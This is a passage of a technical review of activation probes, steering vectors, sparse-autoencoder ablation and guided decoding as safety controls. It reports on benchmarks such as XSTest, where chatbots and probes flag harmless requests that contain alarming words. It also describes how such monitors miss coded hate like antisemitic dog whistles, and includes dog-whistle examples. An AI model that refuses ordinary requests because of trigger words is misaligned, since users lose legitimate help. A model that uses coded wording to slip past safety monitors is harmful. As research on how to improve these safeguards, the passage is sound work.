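Wang and colleagues ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. In one, they replaced the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary was nearly enough to separate the classes in these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it. The comparison didn't include the new datasets, so it doesn't show whether probes fail less badly on them than word counts do.

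In another study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless but kept their form, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, probes trained with Alpaca flagged at most about 17% of the rephrased requests.

This is fairly strong evidence that the form of a request influenced the probes. But GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and a model might treat that as a misspelling of the harmful phrase. The rephrased requests may also have passed because they resembled Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model had written.

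The remaining study tested probes on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The questions came from *XSTest* (2023), which tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* found that several chatbots did, and attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. Probes may therefore share this weakness with the models they read.

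Probes on other layers and other kinds of classifier failed in similar ways. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of each dataset, so they could evidently recognise this kind of harm. It is less clear whether the hidden states that the probes read contained the same judgement, because a model computes different hidden states when it is asked to assess a request than when it only reads it.

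### Probes that beat word counts

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where words are a much weaker clue to whether a prompt is harmful. The dataset has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones with the same kinds of alarming words, so the question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data and compared it with a text-only baseline that counted sequences of three to five characters.

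Tsatsos also tested the probes on prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for needless refusals. These included 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The table gives each probe's AUC, then the share of the safe prompts it flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Safe OR-Bench prompts flagged |
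|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of a sample of ordinary instructions. They responded to more than an alarming tone, since they flagged toxic prompts more often than safe ones that sounded just as alarming. But tone also mattered, because they flagged safe OR-Bench prompts far more often than ordinary instructions. Some of those false alarms could also be errors in OR-Bench's labels.

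Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a similar advantage in probes unrelated to harm. These probes predict whether a chatbot must look up outside information to handle a request, whether it must process the information, and whether it must change something, for example by booking a flight.

The team wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the request. Each request was designed to disguise a property, which probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified correctly 79.09% of the time, compared with 61.82% to 62.27% for three text baselines. The baselines used not only word counts but also a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

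| Disguised property | Requests | Probe | Best text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 77 | 72.73% | 64.94% |
| Needs processing | 70 | 67.14% | 55.71% |
| Changes something | 73 | 97.26% | 79.45% |

The evidence that these probes read meaning is weaker than it looks from the overall figures. The largest gain was on whether a request changes something, a property that Choo and colleagues label strictly by the request's verbs. On the other two properties, the probe led by six requests on one and eight on the other.

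The probes also did better than asking the models, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. On the main test, the probes were right about all three properties for 94.02% of requests, compared with 68.04% for Llama's own answers. The two studies may have reached different results because their categories were not equally familiar to the models. Models already have a usable idea of a harmful request, whereas Choo and colleagues' categories follow special rules. The probes learned these rules from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given a description and four examples.

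### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Tsatsos mostly measured AUC, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Each of Wang and colleagues' new datasets contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so accuracy on each one is the share of requests that fell on the correct side of the threshold.

Those shares are weak evidence of how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly and 1.2% of AdvBench, so its AUC for separating the two could be anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.90. That range rules out a near-perfect ranking but not a fairly good one. The AUC would be about 0.90 if the unflagged AdvBench requests all scored just below the threshold and above every unflagged Dolly request. The probe would then be useless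 at its own threshold but fairly good at a slightly lower one.

Sadhu and colleagues built a mean-difference probe for each of 20 regulatory subjects and tested it on the others. Average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.952 on the original subject to 0.943 on a different one. But a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless cases on the original subject flagged a median of 7% on other subjects, and more than 25% in the worst 5% of pairings.

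Their results also show that a probe can have a high AUC without using the information that should decide the label. The task was to judge whether a case broke a stated rule, yet deleting the rule from every text left the average AUC at 0.955. Evidently, the facts of a case could sound like a violation even without the rule.

Changing the model can also make a threshold less reliable. Tsatsos applied the probes, unchanged, to successors that DeepSeek had made by training the original models further. AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, but the share of safe prompts flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

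Tsatsos also tried a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The default threshold caught more toxic prompts, so this one must be higher. The final probes had trained on all of XSTest, and probes tend to give their training examples extreme scores, so the drop may partly reflect an unusually high threshold.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for malicious requests on 29 datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. One probe, a small neural network, had an average AUC of 0.844 within the seven datasets that contained both harmful and harmless requests, but 0.747 when the researchers pooled the scores from all of them. A score that was high for one dataset could be ordinary for another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise found that its probes' probability estimates fitted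 some datasets much better than others and were mostly too low.

An operator can partly repair a bad threshold without new labelled examples. Harmful posts are rare on most platforms, so the share of all posts that a probe flags is close to its false positive rate. The operator can adjust the threshold until that share is acceptable, but this can't make the probe better at ranking harmful posts above harmless ones.

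### When the ranking fails too

Probes also rank examples less accurately on new data, though this drop is often smaller than the drop in fixed-threshold accuracy. The best probe in *Latent Undertow* had an average AUC of 0.918 on datasets it hadn't seen, compared with 0.998 on familiar data.

Schwarz found that probe performance fell further when harmful and harmless requests shared a topic. The probes were trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested on 70 pairs of machine-written requests that Schwarz reviewed by hand. One request in a pair might ask for help deploying malicious software, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The table shows the range of results across five models for the probes and across two kinds of baseline that use only the text.

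| | AUC on the broad test | AUC on the matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probes | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Text-only baselines | 0.976 to 0.987 | 0.535 to 0.567 |

At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Choosing new thresholds from other matched pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33%, counting missed harm and false alarms equally, so the thresholds can't be the only problem. But the probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones much better than the baselines, which were close to chance, so they had learned more than vocabulary.

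The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. Schwarz's harmful training examples were AdvBench instructions, so the probes may again have responded partly to sentence form, leaving XSTest's prompts unflagged because they were questions. The broad test has the same weakness, since it compares harmful AdvBench requests with harmless XSTest ones.

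Training the probes on matched pairs solved most of the problem. On three of the models, they reached an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they hadn't seen, so the hidden states contained the distinction that the earlier probes had missed. But classifiers that used only word counts, trained the same way, reached about 0.95, so the pairs evidently still contained clues in their vocabulary. Probes on hidden states didn't reliably outperform text-based classifiers.

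These studies suggest that a probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples. Wang and colleagues' harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, so a probe could separate them by style and vocabulary alone. XSTest has alarming words in both classes, and half of Choo and colleagues' training requests came from scenarios that each supplied a request of every type. Both made meaning more useful for separating the examples, and both produced probes that beat text baselines on difficult wording. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that new designs for Google's probes for cyberattack requests coped better with long inputs, but that broad generalisation also required diverse training data.

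### Why these tests say little about coded harm

XSTest, OR-Bench and Schwarz's pairs test whether a probe wrongly flags harmless requests that contain alarming words. Coded harm is the opposite case, where the words are ordinary but their use is harmful.

| | Harmful meaning | Harmless meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | A question about killing a person | A question about killing a Python process |
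| Ordinary words | "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", as an antisemitic code | "Cosmopolitan" in a guidebook |

A probe that relies on vocabulary will tend to flag the Python question and pass the antisemitic code, so many false alarms on XSTest suggest that a probe may also miss coded language. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the probe will catch it. The Python question contains the words that make it harmless, "Python process", but a post with a dog whistle may contain no such clue to its meaning.

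Reducing false alarms can also make a probe miss more harm. Schwarz tried three other kinds of classifier on the same hidden states. None flagged any of XSTest's harmless questions, but at their original thresholds they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs. A developer who chose between probes by their false alarms on XSTest would have preferred these three.

No published study appears to have trained a probe only on openly harmful text and then tested it on dog whistles or euphemisms. Biyik and colleagues trained their probes on euphemisms, Proskurina and colleagues needed labelled examples from the target dataset, and Cheremetiev and colleagues used training data that included implicit hate.

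*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained probes on ToxiGen's statements about minority groups and tested them on others from the same collection. The probes were more accurate on a model trained on text that included 25% 4chan posts, from an internet forum known for abuse, than on a model trained without them. This fits de Kock and colleagues' concern about removing toxic text from training data, but the experiment didn't test whether that concern applies to codes.

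Zhao and colleagues used implicit rewrites of openly hateful tweets, and these rewrites may include coded language. They would suit a first test, in which a researcher could train a probe only on open hate and compare the probe's scores for each original tweet and its rewrite.

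## What steering and guided decoding do to implicit harm

Unlike probes, steering and guided decoding change a model's writing, usually to make it less toxic. A method that responds only to open hate could leave implicit hate in place or make it more common. Researchers usually test these methods on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text snippets. The model continues the opening of each snippet, and a classifier scores the continuations for toxicity. No published study appears to have scored a steering method on dog whistles, so most of the evidence is indirect.

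### Adding a contrast vector

Activation addition, Turner and colleagues' method of building a steering vector from two prompts, works well for steering a model toward a topic. A vector for weddings raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% in GPT-2-XL, an old OpenAI model. The method had a much smaller effect on toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of continuations fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for Meta's OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 (8 billion).

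Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, used many pairs of texts and got larger reductions. They built the pairs in four steps:

1. GPT2-large wrote 10,000 texts without a prompt, and the researchers kept the 500 that Perspective API scored as most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rephrased each one to convey the same meaning in a non-toxic, respectful and positive way.
3. The researchers discarded pairs in which the model found one text much more likely than the other, because the difference might reflect fluency.
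4. They added a cue to each text that marked it as toxic or non-toxic.

Li and colleagues used the average difference between the non-toxic and toxic texts as a steering vector, which they added to the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They steered a head more strongly if a probe on its output was better at telling the two kinds of text apart. They then generated 25 continuations of each prompt, kept the highest toxicity score, and averaged these scores over all prompts. Steering lowered this average from 0.557 to 0.203 for GPT2-large and from 0.539 to 0.296 for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

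The first two steps both limit what the vector can cover. The toxic examples were selected using Perspective API, so they would rarely include kinds of hate that it scores low. The rewriting could limit the vector more. If a toxic text makes a hostile claim about a group, a polite text with the same meaning makes the same claim, but Li and colleagues' method treats it as the non-toxic example. The two texts then differ mostly in rudeness, and steering along that difference could turn open hate into implicit hate. GPT-4 probably softened many of the claims along with the wording, so the vector may also have captured some hostility, but toxicity scores can't show how much.

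Some direct evidence suggests that toxicity vectors favour particular words. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) lists the seven tokens closest to a toxicity vector transferred from one size of GPT-2 to another. Two were insults, and the others included "Redditor" and a string of semicolons. A vector that mainly changes the probability of insults has little effect on a sentence that contains none. In the two-dimensional example, removing the first coordinate leaves the coded part of the post unchanged.

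#### Vectors built from stereotypes

Steering can reduce some implicit harm if the examples used to build the steering vectors contain that harm. *Dialz* (2025) describes vectors built from pairs of sentences in StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes, with 500 pairs about race, 242 about gender and 78 about religion. GPT-4o rated the replies of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, from 1 (least stereotyped) to 10. Steering lowered the ratings more than prompting did in all three categories, and the improvement was largest for race.

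This is the best sign that steering can work on more than open abuse. But readers can recognise most stereotypes from the sentence alone, unlike dog whistles. Each vector also targeted the kind of stereotype found in its examples.

*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (Dubey, 2025) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Probes on GPT-2-large perfectly separated 70 stereotyped statements from 70 neutral ones at some layers, but the only evidence that steering worked is three sample completions. In one of them, the steered model still produced a stereotype, continuing "Men should always be the ones who" with the claim that women should always let the men start.

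### Changing sparse autoencoder features

A contrast vector mixes together everything that differs between its two sets of examples. Sparse autoencoders let an operator pick out narrower properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a hidden state h into a few parts and then rebuilds it from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. The function σ commonly sets negative values to zero, which leaves those features inactive. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common training loss:

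loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. There can be far more features than numbers in h, but only a few are active for any one token. For example, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) used 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, with at most 256 active at a time. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing, such as swearing.

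Each feature has a direction, d, which is one column of W_dec. A feature with an activation of 3 contributes 3d to the rebuilt hidden state. An operator can remove that contribution (ablation) or subtract a fixed multiple of d from the hidden state.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tested both on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They set the size of the fixed subtraction by multiplying a chosen strength by the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. If that maximum were 10, a strength of 2 would subtract 20d at every token, even where the feature was inactive.

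Goyal and colleagues found the features by running a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through the model. They listed the five features with the highest activations and the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then checked descriptions of what each feature responds to and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left three to eight per layer. A feature that responded only to antisemitic uses of "cosmopolitan" could not have made either list, because nothing in the sequence would have activated it. They acknowledge that their procedure may overlook context-dependent toxicity and that their definition of toxicity leaves out hateful and extremist language.

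The tests used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a classifier called Detoxify. Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 for Gemma. Constant subtraction lowered it further, bringing GPT-2 close to zero at a strength of 2, but nearly all of GPT-2's text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Toxicity classifiers give gibberish a low toxicity score, so a low score means little unless the text is readable. Gemma's result is more useful because its toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength while its fluency stayed about the same.

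An operator who already had examples of a code could search for features in the same way, by comparing those active in antisemitic uses of "cosmopolitan" with those active in innocent ones. That would work only if the autoencoder had learned a feature that distinguishes the two uses. A larger autoencoder might be more likely to have one, but it can also split a concept across several narrow features. Goyal and colleagues found that steering with one feature from a 65,000-feature autoencoder left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with one from a 16,000-feature autoencoder. Combining the toxic features they had found in the larger autoencoder reduced the gap to 0.01. If a code's meaning were split this way, an operator who found only one of its features would remove only part of that meaning.

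### Guided decoding

Guided decoding works on the probabilities of the next word instead of the hidden states. The model first proposes candidates with their usual probabilities. An attribute classifier then scores the text so far with each candidate added. In a simple version, the new probability of a candidate x is

P′(x) ∝ P(x) × S(x)

where P(x) is the model's own probability and S(x) is the classifier's estimate that the extended text is harmless. The system rescales the results to add up to one, picks a word, and repeats the process for the next position. A well-known variant, reward-augmented decoding or RAD, uses a reward model, which is a classifier that scores text for quality or safety, to reweight only the most likely candidates.

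The following example uses invented numbers to show how this can affect coded language. Suppose a model is completing "We must stand up to the … elite" in an antisemitic rant, and the classifier recognises slurs but not dog whistles.

| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's estimate that the text is harmless | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur | 20% | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| "cosmopolitan" | 40% | 0.95 | 49.4% |
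| "political" | 40% | 0.95 | 49.4% |

The guide nearly eliminates the slur. Part of the slur's probability goes to the coded word, and the harmless word gains just as much, so the output improves overall. But the number of dog whistles would rise while the toxicity score fell.

A classifier that recognised the code could prevent this by scoring "cosmopolitan" low in the rant and high in a guidebook. Guided decoding has this advantage over a fixed vector because the classifier can reassess the whole text at every word. But whether it recognises the code depends on its training data, and Li and colleagues identify this dependence as a general weakness of these methods.

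Guided decoding can also be slow and make text less fluent. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT2-large alone took 6.1 seconds to continue 100 prompts. It took 7.0 seconds with their steering vector and 21.2 seconds with DExperts, a guided decoding method that runs two extra models. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for another language model to predict, increased from 27.3 to 37.8 with steering and to 74.4 with DExperts.

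### Steering only when a hidden state matches a pattern

Constant steering also affects harmless text, so a vector v that makes a model refuse can make it refuse nearly everything. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second vector, c, to determine when to apply v. Leaving out a small adjustment used in practice, the method measures the match m between the hidden state and c as the absolute value of their cosine similarity. It then adds v, scaled by α, to the hidden state only if m is on the harmful side of a threshold θ.

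Harmful prompts have a higher match than harmless ones at some layers and a lower match at others. Lee and colleagues therefore use their training examples to find the layer and threshold that best separate the two, and whether harmful prompts fall above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with eight billion parameters, the resulting condition was a match below 0.048 at layer 7. Once a prompt meets the condition, the model adds v at every later step of its reply.

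The researchers built the refusal vector by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and 100 of compliant replies. They built the condition vector by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 kinds of harm, with harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows how often three models refused new prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts, unsteered | Harmful prompts, steered | Harmless prompts, unsteered | Harmless prompts, steered |
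|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

These are large gains with little effect on harmless requests, although the models still didn't refuse 9% to 17% of the harmful prompts. The test was also fairly easy for the condition vector, because the harmful prompts covered the same kinds of harm as the training prompts and the harmless ones again came from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues' probes, which also used Alpaca as harmless data, had responded partly to whether a prompt was an instruction or a question, and this test wouldn't reveal the same fault in a condition vector.

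When the condition misses a coded prompt, the hidden state stays exactly as it was, and the model writes whatever it would have written without any control. The overall refusal rate is therefore

refusals = R × s + (1 − R) × b

where R is the share of harmful prompts that meet the condition, s is the refusal rate for those prompts, and b is the model's ordinary refusal rate for the rest. Suppose s is 95% and b is 20%. If the condition catches 90% of openly harmful prompts, the model refuses 87.5% of them. If it catches only 30% of coded ones, the model refuses 42.5%, however strong the refusal vector is. A threshold that suited the training examples can also fail on new ones, as it can for a probe.

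*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal et al.) also tests per-token versions that steer only when a toxic feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum activation. These have the same weakness, because the features come from the list of profane terms and a politely worded dog whistle will probably never trigger them.

Conditional steering makes one part of the problem easier. A refusal vector only has to make the model refuse once something else has detected the code, so it doesn't have to represent the covert meaning of "cosmopolitan". Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, so that a model refused if a prompt matched either hate speech or legal advice. An operator could add a separate condition for coded language without changing the others. The examples used to build that condition would still have to include the code or something close to it. Lee and colleagues built their condition for hate from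 machine-written paraphrases of ordinary instructions.

### How refusal responds to words

A refusal direction is usually the average hidden state of prompts that a model refuses minus the average for prompts that it answers. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes this version, with both averages taken at the last token of the prompt. Recent evidence shows that the individual words in a request, as well as its meaning, have a large effect on whether a model refuses, so the direction might not carry over to coded requests.

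Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one harm word to unrelated prompts. On 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered, putting the word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

The inserted word didn't make the request more harmful. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, which word someone had inserted by accident. Even on prompts where the model nearly always identified it, the word at the end still raised refusal by 33 points.

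To find the direction behind this effect, Zhang and colleagues took 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", and appended each word separately to 96 prompts. They recorded the model's hidden state just before its reply began, then subtracted the neutral word's state from the harm word's for each prompt and pair. The direction, μ, is the average of these differences.

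For Qwen3.5-4B, new harm words on new prompts moved the hidden state the same way in 95% of cases, so the direction, μ, wasn't specific to the words that produced it. Adding 1.5 times μ to the original prompts, which contained no harm words, raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

The researchers then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along its direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime moved it furthest towards refusal. They then appended the ten words with the strongest effect to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. This raised the refusal rate by 37 points more than appending neutral words did.

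Zhang and colleagues built the direction from harm words, so the fact that it responds to them is less informative than the finding that it also controls refusal. The model isn't reacting only to keywords, because in 98.6% of its refusals to those 20 prompts, it treated the added word as part of the request. But a request that uses a dog whistle contains no slur or violent term to move the hidden state in this direction, so any such shift depends on the model understanding the code. This may help explain why models in DogBench gave more harmful replies to dog whistles than to openly abusive terms, though the benchmark's judge used different rules for the two.

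### How the scorer limits the evidence

An evaluation can only show that steering reduces the kinds of harm its scorer detects. Turner and colleagues used Perspective API to evaluate activation addition. Li and colleagues used it both to choose the toxic examples and to score the steered text, so their reductions partly measure how well the vector avoids text that Perspective API scores as toxic.

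The nearest evidence on how that tool handled implied hate comes from Mendelsohn and colleagues, who found that hateful sentences got lower toxicity scores when a dog whistle replaced a group's ordinary name. Their test compared average scores and didn't give the share of implicit hate that the tool would catch. Even so, it shows that if steering only made a model replace a group's name with a code, the toxicity score would tend to fall and the method would look successful.

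Researchers will soon be unable to check the old results with the same tool, Perspective API. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't help users migrate. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the measurement tools researchers rely on.

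Changing the scorer doesn't necessarily make a test cover more kinds of harm. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports toxicity up to 8.2 times lower on Gemma2-2B, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* reports reductions of up to 43% compared with an earlier steering method. Both used RealToxicityPrompts and scored the outputs with a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier, with Llama 3 as a second judge. A language model can in principle recognise coded language that a toxicity classifier misses, but these prompts weren't designed to elicit it.

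#### Rescoring the same text for implicit toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how much the choice of classifier matters, because it scores the same text with two. One, Detoxify, was trained mostly on open toxicity. The other is a version of RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, to detect implicit toxicity.

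IF-Guide changes how a model is trained instead of steering it. It first estimates how much each token in the training data makes toxic continuations more likely, and subtracts the token's estimated effect on harmless ones. It then selects up to 2% of the training tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the most influential ones. During training, the model is penalised for predicting the selected tokens, rather than rewarded as usual.

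Coalson and colleagues compared this method with four others on Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. Word filtering removes training texts that contain banned words, and toxicity filtering removes those that Detoxify scores above 0.25. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model further on people's choices between replies. RAD is the only guided decoding method in the comparison. The table gives the average worst-case toxicity over 25 continuations per prompt, with percentage reductions from the untreated model.

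| Method | Detoxify score | Reduction | ToxiGen classifier score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.585 | | 0.548 | |
| Word filtering | 0.458 | 22% | 0.450 | 18% |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.375 | 36% | 0.404 | 26% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 25% | 0.401 | 27% |
| RAD | 0.162 | 72% | 0.286 | 48% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 80% | 0.245 | 55% |

RAD and IF-Guide are still the best two methods on the ToxiGen classifier, so their benefits aren't limited to what Detoxify measures, but their reductions are much smaller than on Detoxify. Toxicity filtering also looks worse on ToxiGen, while DPO looks about as good as before. One plausible reason is that toxicity filtering and IF-Guide both used Detoxify to choose their examples, whereas DPO relied on human preferences. RAD used its own reward model, which may have learned from similarly overt toxicity.

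False alarms could also explain part of the difference. Each prompt's result is the highest of 25 scores, so one mistaken score is enough to make the prompt look bad, and even a harmless model would score above zero. On nontoxic prompts, RAD and IF-Guide scored 0.175 and 0.172 on the ToxiGen classifier, down from 0.354. The two methods work very differently, so these nearly equal scores might be the lowest the classifier normally gives. They could equally reflect implicit toxicity that neither method removed. People would have to label some of the continuations to find out.

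Even the ToxiGen scores don't isolate implicit hate, because openly abusive text can also score highly, so a drop may come mainly from removing insults. If the classifier has never learned a coded term, it will probably score the term as harmless in both treated and untreated text.

IF-Guide also raised Pythia-1B's perplexity on ordinary web text from 18.7 to 22.2 and lowered its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 50.9% to 46.4%. Coalson and colleagues also tried a steering vector on the untreated model. Worst-case toxicity was 0.47 with the strongest push away from toxicity and 0.69 with the strongest push towards it. They didn't rescore this experiment for implicit toxicity.

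#### A dog whistle counted as safe

Morise comes closest to a steering study that considers dog whistles, because the instructions for its judge, a Qwen model, mention them. The judge scored replies from 0 to 5 on 11 kinds of safety. For hate speech, a reply gets 5 if it has no hateful content, 4 for a "subtle negative stereotype or dog-whistle", 2 for an explicit slur, and 1 for a call to exclude a group or remove its rights.

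Morise used the same scale to choose the examples for the steering vector. A reply counted as safe if it scored at least 4 on all 11 kinds, and as unsafe if it scored 1 or less on any of them. A reply containing a dog whistle could therefore serve as a safe example, and the vector could point towards such replies. A reply whose only fault was a slur would belong to neither group. The vector contrasts severe harm with mild or no harm, which suits its purpose of stopping dangerous replies but does not target coded hate.

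The test used 100 prompts written to trick Llama-3.1-8B into harmful replies. The best steering method raised the average hate speech score from 4.83 to 4.97, where 5 is perfect. The average would be 4.97 if three replies contained a dog whistle, or if one contained a slur, and all the others were perfect.

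## When the same words are harmful in one context and harmless in another

A model's hidden states depend only on its input text and its trained weights. If two people post the same sentence and the model receives nothing else, a probe gives both posts the same score. A control can therefore use context only if that context is in the input.

| Kind of context | What it might reveal about "cosmopolitan" | How it can reach a hidden state |
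|---|---|---|
| Rest of the sentence | Whether the word describes a port or an "elite" | Already in the input |
| Conversation | Whether the comment answers a remark about travel or about Jews | Only if the operator includes earlier comments |
| Speaker and community | Whether the writer reviews hotels or posts on a white supremacist forum | Only if the operator supplies it or the text gives clues |
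| Date and place | Whether the text appeared in Moscow in 1949 or in a recent guidebook | Only if the operator supplies it or the text gives clues |

Supplying context helps only if training has taught the model how to interpret it, and a model can also fail to use context already in its input. The f-word, a slur for gay men, means a cigarette in British slang. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a tweet that used the word in this sense, about smoking 20 cigarettes at once. Perspective API's identity-attack score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the tweet as hate speech, although the word "smoking" made the meaning clear.

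### How context changes a word's hidden state

Context enters a word's hidden state through attention. In each layer, an attention head adds to token i's hidden state a weighted sum over the tokens it can see:

update to hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

V is a table of learned weights. The attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that the head scores as relevant to token i. Later layers take in states that already contain context, so the influence of that context can build up.

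Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, measured how far this process can override a word's usual meaning. They placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid or ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words that revealed which ones were neighbours. Because the placement was random, the model could learn it only from the sequences. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" had similar hidden states. Around layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, matching their assigned positions.

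The effect grew with the length of the sequence. Park and colleagues tracked it by adding up the squared distances between the average hidden states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring pairs

E fell as the sequence got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

But the hidden states kept strong meanings from training. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the normal weekly order still appeared in the two directions along which the hidden states varied most, and the new order appeared in the next two. A dog whistle's ordinary meaning might similarly dominate, with its covert meaning in a weaker direction. A linear probe can read a weak direction, but only if its training examples differ along that direction.

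Moderation is harder than this task in one respect, because a post may give only a few words of context, whereas Park and colleagues' sequences repeated each word many times. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task and found that some models formed the new structure early in the sequence and then partly lost it. As the paper's title suggests, a model may also fail to use a structure that its hidden states contain.

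These results suggest that a probe should avoid early layers, which may still hold mostly a word's ordinary meaning. An operator who supplies a profile or an earlier comment has to put it before the post, or the post's hidden states can't reflect it. The added context also changes the hidden states throughout the post, so a probe trained on isolated posts faces a distribution shift. It might flag a polite reply because some of the hostility in the comment above has carried over. Training the probe on posts preceded by the same kind of context should reduce that risk.

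### Adding the conversation

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked two groups of people to judge whether the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions were toxic. One group also saw the discussion's title and the comment being answered. The groups' majority labels differed for only 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with the context and four only without it.

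The group that saw the context labelled only 16 comments toxic, and nine of those had looked harmless on their own. The numbers are small, but they show how a control could be right about nearly all comments and still miss half of the harmful ones.

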